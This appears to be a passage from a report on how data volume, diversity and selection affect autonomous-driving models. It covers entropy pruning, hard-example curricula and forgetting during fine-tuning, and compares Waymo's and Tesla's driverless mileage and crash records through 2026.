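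Methods for selecting training data have to balance covering the full range of a dataset against matching its proportions. *Diversity Without Labels* (Hindel, Ramtoula et al., 2026) examined 5,265 earlier training runs in image recognition and depth estimation and found that, among subsets of equal size, the better ones tended to do both. But a subset that matches the proportions contains few rare images, and one that covers the full range contains too many unusual ones. The correlations with performance were only about 0.31 for coverage and 0.36 for matching, so neither property is a reliable guide alone. None of those runs trained a driving model, though the selection method developed from the analysis did at least as well as earlier methods on driving too.

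### Discarding repetitive driving

A developer can also start with a large dataset and remove the least useful part. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Data Necessary?*, a study from Tsinghua University, did this using only the paths that the recorded cars took. They laid a grid over the area around the car, counted how many path points fell in each cell, and calculated the entropy of the result:

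H = −Σ (share of points in a cell) × log(share of points in that cell)

Entropy is high when the points are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated in a few cells. If 90 of 100 points lie straight ahead and 10 to the left, the entropy H is 0.33. Discarding 75 of the straight-ahead points raises it to 0.67. The algorithm starts with a random sample, then goes through more demonstrations in batches and keeps those in each batch that would raise the entropy most. This mainly removes demonstrations in which the car is standing still or driving straight.

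They applied it to a million samples from nuPlan, a large public dataset, and tested the resulting planners in closed loop:

| Data removed | Score after entropy pruning | Score after random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| 10% | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| 20% | 82.6 | 82.0 |
| 30% | 83.5 | 74.7 |
| 40% | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| 50% | 79.1 | 72.8 |

The planner trained on a selected 60% of the data scored as well as the one trained on all of it, and much better than one trained on a random 60%. Exactly how much data can be removed before the score drops is uncertain. Random pruning gave a lower score with 30% removed than with 40%, which only noise could plausibly explain, so differences of two or three points mean little.

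The researchers also shrank their planner from 4.1 million weights to 300,000, so that differences would come from the data rather than from spare capacity. As the Cruise results showed, smaller networks level off sooner as data grows, so a full-sized planner might have benefited from the discarded 40%. The test set was also ordinary driving, so it can't show whether pruning hurts the handling of rare events.

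Pruning by path can also discard unusual scenes that the driver didn't react to. If a driver passes a loose horse on the verge without slowing or turning, the path looks like any other straight stretch, and the algorithm may discard the clip. In exchange, the method needs no labels or trained network, and it takes little enough computation to run inside a car, which could help a fleet decide what to upload.

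Repetition within a clip can also be wasteful. In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a driving model trained only on selected key frames had a lower collision rate than one trained on the whole clips.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Waymo researchers had tested a more aggressive version of this idea several years earlier in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). They used more than 14,000 hours of fleet driving, cut into ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample of these segments, Waymo's car was the only thing moving.

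They first trained a model to score how difficult each segment was. Its training examples came from simulations of earlier Waymo planners, and it learned to predict which segments had led to a collision or a near miss. They then sorted the driving into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained planners on different selections. The table shows closed-loop results on 20,000 ordinary test segments, averaged over ten training runs:

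| Training data | Segments with a collision | Segments with any failure | Progress compared with the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Graded schedule, a tenth of the data | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

A 2022 study counted a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route as a failure. By that measure, a planner trained on a random 1,400 hours of driving did as well as one trained on all 14,000. This is limited evidence against volume, because every planner had the same number of training steps, so the one with ten times the data got no extra training to learn from it. Waymo's later study, which increased network size and computation along with the data, found gains up to 447,000 hours. The 2022 result applies to a developer who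 adds ordinary driving and changes nothing else.

Training only on the hardest tenth of the data reduced collisions, especially on the most difficult test segments. On easy segments, this planner did no better than one trained on a random tenth, and often did worse, particularly at staying on the road and on its route. Simple driving had become too rare in its training data. The planner also made less progress.

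The graded schedule avoided most of this. It began with all ten groups in equal proportion and gradually shifted towards the difficult ones, until the hardest group supplied about a third of the examples and the easiest about 1%. The planner trained this way had about 15% fewer collisions than the one trained on everything, and the lowest overall failure rate. It kept only part of the hardest-tenth planner's advantage in the most difficult segments, but it drove competently in the rest.

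Waymo still had to record all 14,000 hours of driving and simulate many of its earlier planners to find the hardest tenth. Bronstein and colleagues suggest using the difficulty scores to find places where difficult situations cluster and sending cars there, which would reduce the driving needed as well as the training.

### Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

The objects a network finds hard to detect are not always the ones it needs more examples of. In another Waymo study, *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) distinguish objects that are hard to detect because they are far away or mostly hidden from objects that are hard because the network has seen few like them. More examples help a network detect an unusual lorry, but not a car that is almost entirely behind a wall.

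One study trained a vehicle detector on a tenth of Waymo's public dataset, then chose about 3% of the remaining objects for people to label. Choosing the objects the detector got most wrong gave lower overall accuracy than choosing at random (0.865 against 0.873). The study's own method looked for objects whose features were unlike those of most others, and could also drop objects that were distant or returned few lidar points. It raised accuracy on large vehicles, used as a stand-in for rare ones, by 31% over a detector that filled in the missing labels automatically. Labelling 6% of the remaining objects was enough to match a detector trained on the fully labelled dataset.

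The search for unusual objects found rare vehicles, such as oversized trucks and flatbed trailers, but it also found labelling errors, where annotators had drawn boxes around the wrong thing. Wrong labels look unusual for the same reason that rare objects do. Suppose a dataset of a million labels has 100 examples of a rare vehicle and 500 mistakes. If a search returns exactly those 600 labels, five in six are wrong, whereas only about 0.05% of the labels in a random sample would be wrong.

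Targeted selection concentrates errors as well as rare events, so people have to check what it finds. Jiang and colleagues sent each selected object to a human labeller. Driving paths are harder to check, because a strange manoeuvre may be either bad driving or a skilled response to something the cameras barely caught.

### Forgetting

When a company finds a weakness in a trained network, it usually trains that network further on new examples instead of starting again. This is called fine-tuning, and it can damage abilities the network already had.

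Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured this in vision-language models, which learn from images and text across the internet before developers adapt them to driving. They collected 1,000 driving images with rare contents, such as animals, debris and unusual vehicles, and asked each model to name the important objects. Another AI model graded each object as clearly noticed, vaguely noticed or missed. The retention rate is the adapted model's score divided by the original model's:

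| Adapted model | Driving data used | Score before | Score after | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 13 datasets | 55.2 | 41.3 | 74% |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | 1 collection of unusual scenes, from 8 sources | 36.8 | 25.2 | 68% |
| Mini-Intern-DriveLM | 1 dataset | 37.1 | 13.3 | 36% |
| WiseAD | 3 datasets | 19.7 | 5.2 | 30%, as reported |

Every adapted model detected fewer rare objects after fine-tuning on driving data than before. The fine-tuning data covered driving in general, but even ImpromptuVLA, whose data focuses on unusual scenes, lost about a third of its score. Developers use these models largely because they can already recognise objects such as horses, which is consistent with Liu and Feng's argument for better generalisation, so fine-tuning weakened the ability the models were chosen for.

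Mao and colleagues conclude that diverse fine-tuning data reduces forgetting. Models trained on many sources mostly retained more, but WiseAD was trained on three datasets and retained the least. The models also differ in size and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity.

A more controlled test used one model with three billion weights and the researchers' own data, 180,000 scenes from 15 sources. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score on questions about traffic from 28.7 to 35.4, but its score for noticing rare objects fell from 36.8 to 23.6. When the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained small add-on modules for different kinds of scene, the model kept 79% of its rare-object score and its traffic score rose to 41.0. These tests measure what a model can name in a picture, so they don't show how much worse it would drive.

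Forgetting also appears in closed-loop driving. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a model that improved with two rounds of reinforcement learning on its own driving. With more rounds, its driving score fell from 78.0 to 73.7, and the share of routes it completed successfully fell from 55% to 45%. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting to recent experience.

Fine-tuning all of a video generator's weights on a handful of rare clips can make its output less varied and harder to control. The usual protection is replay, which means mixing old, ordinary examples in with the new ones. To avoid this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained their generator on equal parts tree-lorry clips and ordinary driving. Small additions seem fairly safe. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), adding a small number of synthetic clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns improved path predictions in those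 situations without hurting the overall result.

The gains from replay plus targeted data can be modest, though. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes fine-tuning a published planner on its original training data mixed with 1,121 generated near-crash scenarios. On 616 dangerous closed-loop tests from the same generator, the failure rate fell from 36.8% with replay alone to 34.0%. On 640 tests from a different generator, it fell by 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error almost as large as the drop. The tests also favoured the new planner, because the researchers picked scenarios that the earlier planners had failed or only narrowly survived.

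## What the records of Tesla, Waymo and other companies show

Tesla relied mainly on recordings from customers' cars, and Waymo on a much smaller fleet of its own, combined with simulation and driverless driving. Both now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Their records are a rough check on the arguments about data volume and diversity, though the companies differ in much more than their data.

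### Miles, cities and cars in late 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles without a human driver) through June 2026. That total covers five metropolitan areas, but Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) counted 11 cities with Waymo service that month, so the true figure may be higher. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, gives Waymo's average for April to June as 3.9 million miles a week. At that pace, Waymo would have reached about 360 million miles by early December.

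Tesla started later, in January 2026, when it began removing safety monitors, the employees who ride along and can intervene, from its robotaxis. The cars had covered 380,000 miles without monitors by 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*) and 1 million by 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of September. These totals imply about 100,000 miles a week in late summer and up to 250,000 in September. In its best week, in October, Tesla reached 558,000. It had aimed for 450,000 a week by the end of the year (Basenor, *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Growth*), so it met its target more than two months early.

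| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (April–June average) | 558,000 (best week, October) |
| Cars | 3,500 (June) | about 1,000 (October), over 1,300 (December) |
| Cities | 11 (June) | 6 without monitors, plus the San Francisco Bay Area with them (September) |

The October figure for Tesla's cars is an estimate by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in its *ODI Resume* (2026). The December figure comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that Kothari cites. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) lists the six cities as Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

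On these figures, Waymo's cars averaged about 1,100 miles a week each, and Tesla's about 560. The actual gap is probably smaller, because some of the 1,000 Teslas were in the Bay Area, where monitors still ride along and the miles don't count as driverless.

In October Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, against a weekly average of 406,000 for Waymo. As Lambert points out, the chart behind the remark compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average from the spring, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Austin accounted for 78% of Tesla's driverless miles that week, while Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did in all its cities combined.

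### What Tesla's 10 million miles include

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying how many had a monitor in the car, but its earlier figures narrow the possibilities. Its first robotaxi safety report gave 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). That is roughly the sum of the driverless totals for September and October.

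If all 10 million miles were driverless, Tesla drove 6.9 million of them in the six and a half weeks after 18 October, or more than a million a week. That would have required its weekly mileage to grow by about 18% every week from the October record.

The total may instead include monitored trips. Basenor reports nearly 2.5 million paid miles by the end of June, and at least 2.1 million of those must have had a monitor aboard. Subtracting them from the total leaves at most 7.9 million driverless miles, which would require weekly growth of only about 8%. Tesla described its growth in September as double-digit each week, so neither reading is implausible. Tesla's driverless total is therefore between 3 and 10 million miles, at most a few per cent of Waymo's.

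The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* explains that a "driverless" car with no monitor inside may still have a remote operator who advises it or approves a manoeuvre, and that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff step in. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote Tesla employee was driving the robotaxi, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors. In most of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't go on by itself. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include no such case.

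### Crash records

Waymo's safety figures are the only ones here that come with a closely matched human baseline. The calculation works as follows:

1. Take the crashes that Waymo had to report to the regulator, whoever was at fault.
2. Count those with a given outcome, such as an injury to anyone involved.
3. Work out how often people crash with the same outcome, from police records for passenger cars in the same cities. Leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.
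4. Raise the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

Up to June 2026, this calculation gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction in step 4, the reduction would still be about 74%. By these figures, Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

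Waymo did the analysis itself, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that reached a similar conclusion. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it includes people driving into Waymo's cars.

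Tesla's statements are harder to use as evidence. In July Ashok Elluswamy reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles. The blog Live in the Future calculated that an average human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same record over that distance. Motorhead counted about nine driverless crash reports that Tesla had filed with the regulator by the end of July, so the claim depends on what Tesla counts as notable.

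According to the October safety report, there were no injuries in 3.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have caused nine injury crashes. Yet The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a federal filing from September about a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour. A passenger later reported seeking medical care. Waymo's definition would count this as an injury crash, but Tesla's apparently doesn't.

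Motorhead lists 24 driverless crashes up to September, or about 12 per million miles. That rate isn't comparable to the 1.28 in the independent study of Waymo, because companies must report even very minor contact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

Injuries in the federal filings are a fairer measure, because both companies file under the same order. If the hospital case was Tesla's only driverless injury crash up to September, its rate was about 0.5 per million miles, close to Waymo's 0.52 in Austin. But one crash is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2.8. That whole range is below the 3.25 of human drivers in Austin, but it includes a rate four times Waymo's.

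Each company's claimed improvement over human drivers isn't a reliable basis for comparison either, because the human baselines differ. For supervised driving, Tesla builds its baseline from national mileage and national crash samples, while Waymo's baselines vary by city, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A car with the same crash rate in both cities could look three times safer relative to human drivers in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

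### Why the company with fewer miles went first

Waymo was running a large driverless service well before Tesla. Its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in 2024 to 500,000 in April 2026, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Waymo's 2025 scaling study used 5.6 million miles driven by its safety drivers. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion supervised miles by the end of September 2025, about a thousand times as many, but its robotaxis still carried human monitors.

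This counts against the strong form of the volume argument, in which the company with the most miles wins, at least as a forecast of who would be first. It is much weaker evidence about which data teaches a network more, because Waymo had other advantages:

- **Sensors.** Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. A network that receives measured distances doesn't have to learn to judge them from pictures.
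- **Maps.** Waymo stores a detailed map of each area, which helps when visibility is poor and leaves the car's computer free to deal with whatever has changed. Tesla's cars have to work out the road as they go.
- **Time.** Waymo said in 2020 that its first 10 million autonomous miles had taken ten years and the next 10 million only about one. Tesla launched its robotaxis, with monitors, in June 2025.
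- **Aims.** Waymo has always prepared one limited area at a time. Tesla was building a product that works almost anywhere with a driver watching, which is a harder problem in one way and a much easier one in another.

All of these differences would let Waymo succeed with less or worse data than Tesla needs. An outsider can't separate their effects from the effect of the data, since no company has trained Waymo's driving system on Tesla's recordings.

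Regulation further complicates the comparison. California requires monitors in Tesla's robotaxis but not in Waymo's, and most of Tesla's cars operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. Axios reports that regulation is limiting Musk's plans to expand quickly. But permits depend partly on a company's safety record, so regulation alone does not explain why a company lacks one.

The records of other companies don't clearly support either side. Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, all Chinese, come second to fourth in the ranking that Axios reports, behind Waymo and ahead of Tesla. None of them has anything like Tesla's customer fleet, so a company evidently doesn't need one to offer robotaxi rides. Mobileye has millions of cars sending back data but doesn't plan to open its own robotaxi service until 2027. Driverless experience doesn't guarantee success either. Cruise reported paid driverless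 trips in California alongside Waymo until late 2023, when it stopped operating because of safety and regulatory problems, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis*.

### Two readings of Tesla's growth

Waymo's supporters can read the order of events as confirming its view that driver assistance is a "false summit". Tesla's supporters can answer that a network that has learned from billions of miles on every kind of road needs little preparation for the next city, so growth under the fleet approach was always going to be slow until the software was good enough and very fast afterwards.

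Some of the evidence fits Tesla's version. Tesla went from having no driverless robotaxis to running them in six cities in under eight months, while Waymo was serving only six metropolitan areas in February 2026, years after it began, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla is enlarging its own test fleet but still relies primarily on customers' cars to improve its software, according to Tesla North's *Tesla's Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). It also already makes cars in large numbers and can add robotaxis without fitting them with lidar.

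Robotaxi mileage mostly measures how many cars a company has decided to run without a monitor. Tesla's supervised total passed 10 billion miles in May, when its driverless cars were covering less than 100,000 miles a week. By October the supervised total had grown by perhaps half, while weekly driverless mileage had grown more than fivefold. James attributes much of the rise in driverless mileage to the removal of monitors outside California. Tesla may have removed them because its network improved or because it became more willing to take risks, and mileage alone doesn't show which.

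Waymo also expanded faster in the same period, from six metropolitan areas in February to 11 cities in June. Both companies' faster expansion may be partly due to something they share, such as better networks and cheaper computing power.

The quality of Tesla's driverless miles will be a better test than their number. If its driverless mileage grew 10% a week, Tesla would match Waymo's spring mileage about 20 weeks after its October record, in early March 2027. That would require about 7,000 cars if each drove as far as it did in October. With tens of millions of driverless miles on record, Tesla's injury rate could be meaningfully compared with Waymo's.

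### New cities as a test of diversity

If a network mostly learns particular streets, it should drive worse in a city it has only recently entered. If it learns driving in general, it should do about as well there. Waymo's results by city allow a rough test, because Austin and Atlanta are much newer to the service than the other three:

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
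|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The newer cities look no worse than the older ones. Los Angeles has the highest injury crash rate despite having eight times Atlanta's mileage, and Austin has the lowest. Austin had only about 11 injury crashes and Atlanta about seven, so Atlanta's true rate could be between about 0.3 and 1.7. Even the top of that range is far below the human rate. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, but this means very little because average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of causing no serious injuries over the same distance.

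This doesn't prove that a network trained in three cities can drive in a fourth without local preparation. The older cities' averages include years of driving with earlier software, while Austin and Atlanta started with later versions. Waymo also chooses when to open in a city, so one where its cars were driving badly would not appear in the table. It maps each area before opening, and describes using maps to "jump-start" its checks of a new area so that it can offer driverless rides from the first trip. Its record therefore shows that the network, the map and local testing work together in a new place, but not how much each contributes. All five areas are also in the United States and rarely get snow.

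Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception to the independent study's favourable result. Yet Austin has one of the larger reductions in Waymo's own table. Both can be right, because Waymo's figures include only crashes with injuries, and a car can avoid those well but still have many minor collisions. Problems in a newer city might well appear first as minor collisions.

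Tesla's expansion would be a purer test of a general network, because its cars don't depend on detailed maps made in advance, but there is little data so far. Outside Austin, its driverless cars covered about 120,000 miles in the record October week, an average of 24,000 in each of the other five cities. At 24,000 miles a week, human drivers with Austin's injury rate would take about 13 weeks to have one injury crash. James notes that Tesla had not released a breakdown of its unsupervised miles by city by September, and even Austin's cars drove with monitors for seven months before Tesla began to remove them.

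The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Road to Autonomy's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxi Miami Field Report* describes rides in Austin, Houston and Miami. The passengers found Miami, one of the newer cities, the smoothest. Their car pulled over for an ambulance and crossed two deeply flooded stretches of road at 8 miles per hour, but it also waited nearly five minutes after a piece of bark fell from a tree. These rides are an encouraging sign of general driving skill, but a few rides can't reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 miles.

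Moving to another country is harder, since signs, markings and habits all change. In China, where Tesla had only internet videos as local training material, FSD had to rely largely on what it had learned elsewhere. But a launch there or in Europe with a responsible driver behind the wheel demands much less of the software than a robotaxi does, and the miles driven don't show how often that driver had to step in. The Chinese robotaxi companies have gone further in deploying paid services abroad. Axios reports that all three are doing so with partners such as Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab across cities in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. But a paid service may still have a human monitor in the car, as Tesla's did in Austin, so the number of countries a company operates in doesn't measure how well its software adapts to new ones.
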